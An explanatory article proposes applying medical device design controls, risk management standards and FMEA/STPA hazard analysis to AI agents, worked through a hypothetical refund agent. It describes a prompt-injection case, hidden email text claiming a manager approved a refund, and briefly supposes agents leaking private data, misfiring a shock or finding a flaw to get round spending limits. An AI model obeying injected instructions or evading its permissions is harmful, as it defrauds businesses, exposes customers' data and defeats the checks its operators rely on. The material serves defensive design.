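# Medical Device Design Controls Applied to AI Agents

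## What medical device design controls are and why they are proposed for AI agents

Design controls are the legally required procedures for planning, specifying, reviewing, testing and changing the design of a medical device. A company that makes infusion pumps, or software that reads heart traces, must write down what the product is for and look for ways it could hurt someone while the design is still easy to change. It must then turn what it finds into requirements, test the product against them and keep the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces these duties, and its *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) describes the controls as "a system of checks and balances". They bind the maker of an AI agent only if the agent is a medical device. The proposal is to apply them also to agents that pay refunds, write code or run a warehouse.

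### What an agent is, and how its actions do harm

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through tools. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, similarly defines agent systems as "capable of planning and taking autonomous actions".

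A shop might use an AI agent to handle complaints. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, pays the refund and sends a confirmation. The model chooses each action based on the result of the previous one, rather than following a preset order. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of steps, tool calls and intermediate states in one run.

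When a chatbot misstates a returns policy, an employee can still catch the error before any money moves, but an agent that makes the same mistake has already paid the refund. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) describe a more serious hypothetical case, in which a hospital monitoring agent encounters a rare but harmless heartbeat irregularity. The agent has no category for the irregularity, so it classifies it as cardiac arrest and, because it has authority to treat, delivers a high-voltage shock. A conventional diagnostic system would pass the same error to a clinician, who could overrule it.

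An agent can also cause harm in the middle of a run, where a check of the final answer misses it. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on how to validate agents, points out that a faulty sequence of database writes and calls to other systems may leave those systems in an inconsistent state even when the result looks correct. For example, if the shop's agent refunds the kettle twice but reports one refund, its message to the customer still looks correct. Agents' greater autonomy also makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

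Oversight of agents therefore has to cover more than what the model writes. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) says it should also cover which tools an agent may use, which actions need approval, how the operator logs activity, and who is responsible if an action harms someone. Most of these are decisions that somebody makes, or fails to make, while designing the agent.

### The US rule

The FDA's first manufacturing rule for devices, issued in 1978, covered how companies made, packed, stored and installed their products, but not how they designed them. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 28 November 1990 gave the agency authority to regulate design before production, after findings that faulty design caused a large share of recalls. The FDA used this authority in its *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996). The regulation took effect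 in June 1997, but the FDA waited another year to enforce the design requirements so that companies and its own inspectors could learn them.

The FDA needed one rule to fit products from simple hand tools to computer-controlled surgical machines, so it prescribed a framework and left the details to manufacturers. Each manufacturer writes procedures suited to its product and must then follow them.

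The current version dates from 2 February 2026. The rule that introduced it (FDA, 2024) replaced most of the old text with ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device makers, after the agency found the two sets of requirements "substantially similar". The new Quality Management System Regulation incorporates the standard by reference, which gives its text the force of law. Clause 7.3 of the standard covers design and development. The new regulation also puts more emphasis on risk management, which the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) states the framework "now specifically requires".

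US law sorts medical devices into classes I, II and III by rising risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), manufacturers must follow the design controls in clause 7.3 for all class II and III devices and a few class I devices, such as surgeons' gloves. They must also follow them for any class I device automated with software, even where the risk is low. If a manufacturer breaks the rule, its device is considered "adulterated", and the FDA can act against both the device and the person responsible.

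### The stages and the records they leave

Clause 7.3 divides the work into eight stages. Each stage produces a record, and these records make up the design file, which the older regulation called the design history file.

| Stage | What the maker does | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets out stages, reviews, responsibilities, resources and methods of tracing | Design and development plan |
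| Inputs | Turns the intended use, the results of risk management and the applicable law into testable requirements | Approved requirements |
| Outputs | Produces the design itself | Specifications, drawings or code, with acceptance criteria |
| Review | Brings a suitable team together to judge whether the design can meet the requirements | Findings and agreed actions |
| Verification | Checks the outputs against the inputs | Test plan, with methods, pass marks and statistics, and results |
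| Validation | Checks representative units against the intended use, before release | Validation plan and results |
| Transfer | Confirms that production can reproduce the design | Final production specifications |
| Changes | Reviews, tests and approves each change before making it | Change record, with its effect on the rest of the product |

*Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, an FDA training presentation by Tartal, illustrates these steps with the example of a "portable" device. The maker first defines portable as a weight of 3 pounds, plus or minus 1 kilogram. Somebody notices the mixed units and corrects the tolerance to 1 pound. The finished design weighs 3.2 pounds, which passes. A review then identifies users nobody had considered, lifeguards and the Coast Guard, who already carry a lot of other equipment, so the team adds a requirement that the device fit in a standard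 emergency bag.

To verify the device, the maker puts it in a packed bag and finds that it fits. For validation, Coast Guard crews at several locations carry production units in their own bags and report that they hardly notice the weight. Later the maker wants the device to fit a life-vest pocket instead, and that change goes through both kinds of test again. Tartal made up this example for teaching, and it shows how the controls can expose a units error on paper and forgotten users in a meeting.

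Verification is evidence that a product meets its written requirements, while validation is evidence that it meets its users' needs and its intended use in realistic conditions. Tartal describes the difference as "I made the device correctly" versus "I made the correct device". Suppose the shop's agent is required never to pay more than $50 without an employee's approval. Its developer verifies this by running many expensive complaints through the agent and inspecting the payment log. The agent could pass every test and still turn away most of the customers whom the shop owes money. Only validation with real complaints and the people who make them would reveal this.

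For software, the design outputs are mostly documents and code. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024) lists code, test cases and architecture descriptions among them. The FDA recommends that a company start design controls once it has finished research and shown that the idea can work, and requires them before any clinical evaluation starts. Its 1997 guidance also warns against treating an early prototype as a finished design, because early prototypes lack safety features. Developers of AI agents can be tempted to make the same mistake, since a good demonstration can become a product within weeks.

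### What IEC 62304 and ISO 14971 add

ISO 13485 covers medical devices of all kinds, from scalpels to software, and offers programmers little guidance. IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2006 and amended in 2015, sets out processes for developing software, from planning and requirements through architecture to system testing. It also covers maintaining the software, managing its risks, tracking versions and resolving reported problems. The amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), excludes validation and final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software, so a maker who fully followed IEC 62304 would still have to show that the program suits its users.

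How much of this work a maker must do depends on a safety class. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, gives the three definitions:

- Class A: a failure would cause no injury, or leaves only a minimal and acceptable risk.
- Class B: a failure could cause a non-serious injury.
- Class C: a failure could cause serious injury or death.

These letters classify software and are separate from the device classes I to III. When a maker assigns the class, it must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation. The class therefore depends on the severity of the possible harm, and the maker doesn't need to estimate how often the software fails, which would be hard to defend for a language model. The maker may, however, take account of safeguards outside the software, according to MathWorks, which sells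 engineering software. A spending limit inside the shop's payment system would count because it applies whatever the model decides, but an instruction in the model's prompt would not.

The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would merge classes B and C, leaving two levels of rigour, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The Johner Institute does not expect publication before late 2028 or 2029, and the amended 2006 text remains current until then.

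ISO 14971 covers risk management for the whole device, from the first search for hazards to the information collected after sale. Using the two standards together takes a lot of work to link records. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) describes how manufacturers have to connect each safety record to the functions, requirements, software components, design decisions and test evidence it concerns. These recorded links are called traceability.

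### Following the controls and getting permission to sell

New medical devices are subject to two separate checks before sale, design control and review by the regulator. Federal law requires the review for moderate- and high-risk devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* describes the two main routes through it. For premarket approval, the maker runs clinical studies and submits evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without clinical data and at much lower cost.

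The statute separates design controls from premarket review. The authority Congress granted in 1990 extends to "pre-production design validation", which the U.S. Code (2010) says covers a process for assessing a device's performance "but not including an evaluation of the safety or effectiveness of a device". An inspector of design controls therefore examines how the company worked, not whether the product is good enough to sell, which is a matter for premarket review. Most low-risk devices that run on software are already subject to design controls but not to premarket review.

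So an AI developer could adopt the controls without waiting for any agency to license AI agents, but it would have no government inspector to check its work. The FDA's answers to common questions, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), explain that investigators may now read a device maker's internal audits and its audits of suppliers, which the old regulation shielded from them, and that a private certificate of conformity with ISO 13485 exempts no one from inspection. A developer that adopted the controls voluntarily would need some substitute for this outside review, because otherwise its design file would show only what the company chose to include.

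### The case for borrowing the controls, and the main doubt

Design controls are proposed for AI agents partly because they have never depended on a particular technology. The FDA wrote in 1997 that they "may be applied to any product development process", and its main practical argument, that errors cost less to correct early, holds for agents too. In one of its examples, the makers of an x-ray system gave control of exposure to software, discovered late in development that several faults could overexpose the patient, and had to add an expensive independent timer. A developer who asks before building an agent what harm a wrong payment or a deleted file could do can still withhold the tool or cap the payment. Almohammadi and colleagues add that a check which starts once the agent is already deciding may come too late for an instant, irreversible action, so engineers should set the conditions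 for handing over to a human at design time. Their evidence for this is modest. They applied their safeguard after the fact to recorded runs of seven language models on 208 harmful-task scenarios, and it meaningfully raised refusals for only two models, both of which already refused more than 80% of the time. Mirto and colleagues offer broader support, judging from the literature rather than from an experiment that hazard analysis, component tests, fault injection (breaking a part on purpose to see what follows) and change control all remain essential for agents, each within a limited scope.

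The main doubt is that design controls depend on behaviour that a maker can specify and repeat. A device's weight stays the same from one test to the next, but the shop's agent may produce different trajectories when given the same complaint twice, because the model's choices are partly random and its tools may return different results. Mirto and colleagues add that goals such as "escalate appropriately" depend on context and are hard to capture fully in written requirements. Granlund and colleagues have a similar concern about medical AI that keeps learning in use, since the controls "assume a fairly static risk profile". Randomness is probably the lesser problem. Clause 7.3 already has makers include statistical techniques in their test plans, and engineers have long tested distributed software that does not run the same way twice. The harder problem is that nobody can list in advance every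 sequence of actions an agent might take, so even a very large set of test runs covers an unknown share of them. An agent with memory, which carries notes from one customer to the next, is also no longer quite the system that passed the tests. A developer can restrict what the agent may do until the requirements are testable, but each restriction gives up some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

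## Defining the agent's use and analysing its hazards during design

Design controls begin with a written statement of what the product is for, because the same product can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. The shop's complaints agent, whose design is now fixed, reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and replies to them. It issues refunds of up to $200 without an employee's approval, and it can hand a case to staff.

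### The intended use

The intended use is the maker's statement of what the product does, for whom and under what conditions. For the refund agent it might read:

> The agent handles emailed refund requests from customers of one kitchenware shop about orders from the past 90 days. It checks each order against the returns policy, then either refunds up to $200 per order to the card used for the purchase or hands the case to an employee. It does not change account details, investigate fraud or serve trade customers.

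Small differences in wording change what the agent is allowed to do. "Refunds of up to $200" leaves open whether the limit applies to each payment, each order or each customer. If it applies to each payment, the agent could refund a $900 order in five payments of $180. "Per order" rules that out. Requiring refunds to go "to the card that paid for it" prevents a stranger who fools the agent from choosing where the money goes.

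If the shop widens the statement to "any billing problem", the agent needs permission to change addresses and payment cards. A fraudster could then use it to redirect a customer's next delivery, so the analysis has to cover identity theft. If the shop instead narrows the statement to orders the warehouse has already logged as returned, the agent no longer judges whether a kettle arrived broken. The analysis then doesn't have to cover most false claims, but the agent can't help customers who are unable to send the goods back.

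The setting matters as much as the task. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* gives the example of an infusion pump, where the same technical failure can have different safety consequences depending on the patient and the intended use. Similarly, if the refund agent confuses two customers, it could reveal that someone bought a kettle when used by a kitchenware shop, or that someone takes HIV medication when used by a pharmacy.

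ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also requires the manufacturer to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For this agent, that includes customers claiming that intact goods are broken and busy staff forwarding trade customers' emails to it. Those emails will arrive even if the intended use statement excludes trade customers, so the agent needs a way to recognise them and hand them over. The analyst also has to consider everything the agent's permissions allow, however narrow the statement is. If the agent's login to the payment system allows refunds of $5,000, the analysis has to cover refunds of that size.

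### From hazard to residual risk

ISO 14971 requires the maker to decide in advance which risks it will accept, and then to identify hazards, the hazardous situations they can lead to, and the harm that could result. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The refund agent's authority to pay out money is a hazard, and so is its access to customers' addresses, though neither hurts anyone by itself. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people or property to a hazard. One would arise if the shop had two customers called Maria Lopez, the lookup returned the wrong one, and the agent drafted a reply containing that customer's address. Harm would follow if the reply reached somebody who used the address to find her. The standard defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment, so the developer of a commercial agent would have to state that lost money and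 exposed personal data count too.

For a medical device, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. AI developers may have learned a different definition. ISO (2025), in final draft guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, notes that general AI standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That definition suits business planning, but a device maker has to assess who could be hurt, how badly and how often.

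If a risk exceeds the limit, the maker chooses risk controls in a set order of preference. The first choice is a safer design, such as a lookup tool that never shows the agent an address. The second is a protective measure, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing an address. The last is information for users, such as warnings and training. A line in the prompt that tells the model not to reveal addresses is closer to a warning than to a protective measure.

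The maker then checks that each control works and creates no new hazard. The address filter, for instance, might block a reply that a customer needs. The remaining risk is called the residual risk. If it is too high and no further control is practicable, the maker must show that the product's benefits outweigh it. The maker also judges all the residual risks together, since a shop that can tolerate one fraudulent refund of $200 may not tolerate a hundred. The maker reviews the whole analysis before release and keeps collecting information afterwards.

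### Why the probability of software failure is hard to justify

Engineers can measure how fast the metal in a hip implant fatigues, but a conventional program doesn't wear out. A flaw in it causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions arise, so the probability of failure depends on how often users create those conditions. A language model's output also varies by chance, and testing can put only a loose upper limit on how often this causes failures. If the refund agent makes no wrong payment in 30,000 independent trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. That limit applies only while future emails resemble the test emails, and it will mean little once customers who want money they aren't owed look for wordings that work.

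Device makers split the probability of harm into two parts: the chance that a hazardous situation arises, and the chance that it then leads to harm. Where a software failure would start the sequence, they assume that the failure will happen, as they do when assigning a software safety class, and estimate only the probability of what follows outside the software. If they can't estimate the probability of harm at all, ISO 14971 requires them to list the possible consequences and base their risk decisions on those.

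For the refund agent, the developer assumes that the model will one day approve a fraudulent claim. The harm then depends on how much money can leave, where it can go and how long the fraud can run before somebody notices. A limit of $200 per order, a rule that refunds go to the original card and a daily ceiling of $2,000 in the payment system address all three, whichever model the developer uses. The drawback is that the analysis treats a failure that would happen once in ten years like one that happens every afternoon, so choosing a more reliable model does not reduce the assessed risk.

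The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the classic case of a flawed hazard analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, mention it among accidents caused by software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. In an investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found that the maker's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors. Its engineers reasoned that testing had reduced such errors and that software doesn't wear out, so they counted only computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random interference. Their analysis still gave a probability of 4 in a billion that the computer would select the wrong treatment mode, without justifying the number.

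The maker of the Therac-25 had dropped hardware interlocks that protected patients on the earlier Therac-20 and relied on software instead. In two of the accidents, an operator corrected the treatment type on screen while the machine was still setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the software did not detect the change. An engineer who assumed the software would fail would have asked what else protected the patient from the beam.

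### The refund agent under FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component of a system could fail and what the effects would be. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a common version, in which the analyst divides the system into components, writes down what each one does, and lists its possible failures with their causes and effects. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 5 on severity, probability and detectability, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the method to AI by adding failures in data, models, tools and human organisation, and, for agents, failures in planning and action.

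The scores below are illustrative. A 5 for detection means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure.

| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Probability | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email reader | Loses an attached photo | Agent refuses a valid claim | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Account lookup | Returns a customer with the same name | Reply reveals a stranger's address | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
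| Language model | Misreads the returns policy | Shop pays a refund it doesn't owe | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Language model | Obeys an instruction inside an email | Shop pays a false claim or leaks account data | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 |
| Payment tool | Times out after paying, so the agent tries again | Customer receives two refunds | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 |

The hazard with the highest score is prompt injection. A customer's email might contain a sentence, in white text on a white background, saying that the manager has approved the refund and the agent should pay at once. The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably tell which words carry authority. If it follows the hidden sentence, nothing has broken, because the model is designed to follow written instructions. FMEA can still cover this because device engineers define failure broadly.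 The glossary in *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* describes failure as an inability to achieve a purpose, which can happen "with no faults". However, the FMEA table will include prompt injection only if someone thinks to add it.

The scores deserve less trust than the rows. If the analyst rates the probability of injection at 1 instead of 3, injection's score falls from 60 to 20 and it drops from the top of the table to the bottom. Nobody can justify either rating, because both are estimates of the probability of software failure. Multiplying the ratings also hides differences in severity, so revealing a stranger's address scores the same as paying a refund in error. If the analyst assumes that every failure will happen and enters 5 for each probability, the address scores 80 and the refund 40.

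Hospitals have run into the same problem, with a less severe failure ranking above a more severe one. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre that scored failures on ten-point scales. Overriding a failed dose check scored 9 for severity and 360 overall, while coaching a patient's breathing when it wasn't needed scored 5 for severity and 400 overall.

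### The refund agent under STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses to be avoided and works down to the actions that could cause them. It treats safety as a control problem, so it can find accidents in which no component fails. For the refund agent, the losses are that the shop pays money it doesn't owe, a customer doesn't get money they are owed, and personal data reaches the wrong person.

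The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Managers set the refund policy and instruct the agent. The agent commands the payment system, the account lookup and the outgoing mail, and can hand cases to employees. It receives order records, payment confirmations and customers' emails as feedback. The diagram exposes the injection problem before anyone has thought of an attacker, because customers' emails, which should only inform the agent, arrive through the same text channel as the managers' commands.

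For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to withhold it, to give it, to mistime it, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The answers are the unsafe control actions. The analyst turns each one round to get a constraint, a statement of what the system must enforce. For the action "issue a refund", the analysis might begin like this:

| How the action goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
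|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent doesn't pay a customer whose order qualifies | The agent pays every qualifying claim or hands it to staff within two working days |
| Given | The agent pays because the email told it to | The payment system accepts a refund only if the shop's own records show that the order qualifies |
| Mistimed | The agent pays before the system has recorded an earlier refund | The payment system accepts no new refund until it knows the result of the last one |
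| Continued too long | The agent keeps making small refunds on one order | Refunds on an order never total more than $200 or the price paid |

The constraint on injection puts the decision where the email can't influence it, because no developer can guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in emails. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, adds "if-then" constraints for when the system has already entered a hazardous state. For the refund agent, one might be that if refunds pass $2,000 in a day, the payment system refuses more until an employee has looked at them.

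Both analyses identify the double refund and the injected instruction. FMEA also identifies the lost photo, a small technical fault that an analyst studying control actions could easily miss. STPA identifies the split refunds and the late payments, where no component has failed. It also identifies a problem with the action "hand the case to an employee", because staff will start approving cases unread if the agent hands over too many. One worked example can't show which method is better, because an analyst who has just finished an FMEA brings its findings to the STPA.

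Interactions between components may matter more for agents than for older software. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) classified 385 faults from 40 widely used code repositories and found that failures rarely stayed within one component. Programmers had reported and closed these faults in agent software, so they don't show how often deployed agents harm anyone. They do suggest that a component-by-component FMEA should be followed by a review of the connections between components.

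### From hazards to rules for tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive rules that a computer could enforce on an agent. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using tools that list events, change events and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the colleague why. This disclosure happens without an attacker or a tool failure.

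Doshi and colleagues begin their version of STPA by identifying the people the agent affects and what each of them values. The user values privacy and the other event attendees value prompt notice, so the losses are leaked information and late updates. They use these losses to derive requirements in ordinary language, and then specifications precise enough to check. One specification treats event details as confidential from anyone who isn't attending and bars them from emails to those people. Another requires an email to every attendee immediately after any change to an event.

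A developer can enforce such specifications by blocking a sequence of tool calls, requiring it, allowing it without asking, or making a person confirm it. The refund agent's rules might block replies that contain another customer's data, require an account lookup before any refund, allow refunds under $200 to the original card, and send everything else to an employee for confirmation. Doshi and colleagues insist that something outside the agent should apply the rules. They also want to reserve confirmations for decisions that could lead to a real loss, because people who see too many requests stop reading them.

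Their demonstration is narrower than this design. They described the tools, data labels and rules in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in formal logic, and had its analyser search every possible run up to a set length. The analyser quickly found runs that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were applied. Harmless runs, such as rescheduling an event and notifying the participants, remained possible. This is good evidence that the rules work as intended within the model, but it doesn't show that a working agent stays safe or useful under them.

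The program that would intercept each tool call is still only planned, as are the evaluation on real tools and the compulsory labels the program would use to identify private data and tools that can send data out. The labels are probably the weak point, because a rule against sending private data fails if somebody has marked the data as public. Doshi and colleagues also accept that tools from an open market would need some further way to establish trust.

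### Language models as hazard analysts

This analysis takes skilled people a long time, so researchers have tried using language models for it. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on this approach, including 29 on FMEA and 10 on STPA. The models quickly produced useful suggestions, but they also missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, left assumptions unstated and proposed weak safeguards.

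The largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the car industry. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on cases from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers had analysed in real projects. Every case involved a car that accelerates or drives its wheels when it shouldn't, in varying traffic, weather and road conditions. The models had to describe the hazard and then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well a driver could control it. A fixed table converts the ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the later requirements must be.

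The models were good at naming the people at risk but poor at rating the risk. The best score for the safety level, averaged over its classes, was 0.261, where 1 is perfect. A crude set of hand-written rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. In one case a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers judged that the driver could probably cope, but the model rated the situation as nearly uncontrollable and raised the safety level by two steps.

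Underrating a hazard is more dangerous than overrating it, and the models did so more often when asked to write out their reasoning first. The share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are suited to exploring and documenting hazards. But their results seem to cast doubt even on exploration, since no model scored above 0.20 out of 1 for reproducing the experts' causal chain in its setting. The models' descriptions typically left out details such as the downhill road or the distance to the car in front.

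Better software around the model can fix some of the omissions. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues describe an STPA tool in which ordinary code creates a blank for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each blank or explain why the combination doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. This guarantees that the table covers every listed controller and control action, but the model still writes that list freely and may leave some out.

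Tetteh and colleagues also ran STPA on the tool itself. One hazard they found is that a tampered system description could steer the analysis, much as the injected email could steer the refund agent. They designed eight principles to govern the tool, including logging every call and resisting such tampering. A pair of leading models recovered all eight principles from the tool's design, while a weaker pair recovered three. A developer who uses a model to look for an agent's hazards therefore needs to record which model they used, and an engineer needs to check the result.

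### How many hazards each method finds, and how far analysts disagree

Leveson, who invented STPA, wrote the *STPA Handbook* with John Thomas. Although the handbook reports that STPA found all the causes of accidents that older methods found, and many more, in every comparison, independent comparisons are less favourable to STPA.

Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't react. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. After matching the two lists, they counted 30 distinct hazards, 11 found only with STPA and 8 only with FMEA. One of those 8 was an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device, the closest thing in the study to an email with a fake order from a manager. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals. But one researcher did the STPA and another, with 20 years of industry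 experience, did the FMEA, so the different results may be due to the analysts rather than the methods.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment that avoids part of this problem. They trained 21 students in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis and divided them into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance). They then pooled the groups' safety requirements and calculated the share that came from each method.

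| Method | Mean share of pooled requirements | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA's lead was statistically significant, but it comes from only nine sessions by beginners. The pool includes only requirements the students thought of, so one that every group missed does not lower any method's score. The table shows most clearly that each method, used alone, missed more than half of the requirements the three found together.

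Comparisons that start from a known accident tend to favour STPA's approach. *A systems theoretic application to design for the safety*, a thesis on a medical diagnostic analyser, concludes that an accident investigation based on the same theory as STPA was more effective than the manufacturer's original failure analysis. But knowing what went wrong gives an investigator an advantage over the designers.

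Differences between analysts may matter more than differences between methods. Two British hospital groups separately used FMEA to analyse how staff give the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared analyses of the same two drugs with the hospitals' incident reports. The teams had not listed omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often, and their scores did not correlate significantly with the incident data. In the British radiotherapy study, individual ratings for 17 of 34 failures differed by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale before the team met to agree on them.

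STPA has no clear advantage here. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* compared it with two other systems-based methods and found weak to moderate stability and accuracy in all three. *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a set of MIT slides, offers a more structured final step for STPA and lists "less dependence on who is doing the analysis" among the benefits.

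Describing each failure as a specific scenario helps scorers agree. In *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, physicists from several institutions gave widely varying scores until they rewrote the failures this way, after which the spread narrowed. For the refund agent, scorers are more likely to agree on "The agent pays a $180 claim because hidden text says the manager approved it" than on "model error". Lack of time is harder to overcome. Hospital staff in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* proposed 19 analyses over six months and completed 8, dropping 7 of the rest because participants had no time.

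A developer would do best to have two people analyse the agent separately, using different methods, and merge their lists of hazards. The overlap between the lists also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both people missed. If the overlap is small, there are probably many more to find.

### Whether anyone can list the hazards of an open-ended agent

All these methods depend on someone thinking of the hazard. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents as particularly hard to manage because an unpredictable model makes decisions whose effects compound, and because the same framework can do very different jobs with different tools. Hazard analysis could not succeed if it required a complete list of what an agent might do.

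Under ISO 14971, the maker lists known and foreseeable hazards and adds to the list after release. More importantly, a developer can control an action without foreseeing the reasons for it. The refund agent has four control actions: looking up an account, issuing a refund, replying and handing over a case. With four ways for each to go wrong, the basic STPA table has 16 entries, which two people could work through in about a day. The model may pay a false claim because of hidden text, a misread policy or a cause no one foresaw. In each case, the payment system caps the refund at $200 and sends it to the original card.

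Permission settings work well for refunds, because another program can check a refund's amount and destination. They work less well for the agent's other outputs. For example, a customer with a cracked kettle might ask whether it is safe to use until the replacement comes, and the agent might say yes. "The agent gives a reply when the reply is unsafe" is a valid entry in the table, but no permission setting can separate safe advice from dangerous advice. The developer could restrict the agent to approved templates, but that would make it less useful.

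Actions that are harmless on their own can also be hazardous in combination. For example, an agent that can look up an account and send an email can leak data by doing both. Four actions allow more than a million different ten-step sequences, too many for an analyst to inspect individually. Rules like those of Doshi and colleagues cover whole families of sequences, which is the right approach in principle, but someone still has to recognize that a family is dangerous.

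The reply is weakest for a general-purpose agent with a command line and internet access. Its list of actions is short, but "run a command" covers almost anything a computer can do. Doshi and colleagues concede that general agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precise safety requirements for them, and they would keep agents out of some high-stakes settings entirely. Permissions also protect only as long as the agent can't get around them. For example, a $200 limit may not hold if the agent can find a flaw in the payment system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes this as a separate constraint, requiring safeguards to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times.

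An analyst can still list the files, accounts and machines such an agent can reach, and consider the worst use of each. This analysis is much coarser than the one for the refund agent, and it leads mostly to decisions about access. If the worst use of a permission is intolerable and no control outside the model can prevent it, the developer should withhold the permission.

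## Writing testable requirements and tracing them to design and tests

The hazard analysis of the refund agent produced constraints, including a $200 limit on total refunds per order. Design controls require the developer to turn each hazard into at least one requirement, a testable statement of what the product must or must not do. The FDA considers writing requirements the "single most important design control activity" and estimates that it can take 30% of the time spent on a complex device.

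### What makes a requirement testable

The FDA considers a requirement unambiguous if someone can check it by an objective method. Its example of an ambiguous requirement is that a catheter must "withstand repeated flexing", which one engineer might test with five flexes and another with five hundred. A better requirement is that the catheter must not crack or deform after fifty cycles of being wound into a coil 50 mm across and straightened. A reviewer can then judge whether fifty cycles are enough.

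According to *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), a software requirement should state the relevant conditions, the interaction that triggers the behaviour, and the outcome an observer should see. "The agent takes care with large refunds" contains none of these. A testable version would be: "If an order has already had $150 in refunds and the agent requests another $60, the payment system refuses and sends the case to staff."

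Numbers in requirements also need to be fully specified. The FDA regards a diameter of 3.5 mm as incomplete until the maker adds a tolerance. Similarly, the refund agent's developer has to say whether the $200 includes delivery charges, and which exchange rate applies to a customer who paid in euros. If nobody knows a figure yet, the FDA lets the maker write "to be determined" so that reviewers can see the gap and follow up.

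Requirements also need to reflect the conditions of use. According to the FDA, makers often specify laboratory conditions for devices that people will use at home, where the air may be far more humid. An agent's developer makes the same mistake by testing the agent only on tidy emails about a single order. Real customers forward long chains of old messages, switch languages and attach photos of the wrong product.

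### A hard limit and a behavioural rule

Ordinary code can enforce some of the refund agent's requirements whatever the model does. These are hard limits. Others are behavioural rules, which depend on the model's choices. Here is one of each:

> R1 (hard limit): No order receives more than $200 in refunds without an employee's approval.
>
> R2 (behavioural rule): The agent does not issue a refund solely because of a demand in text it has retrieved.

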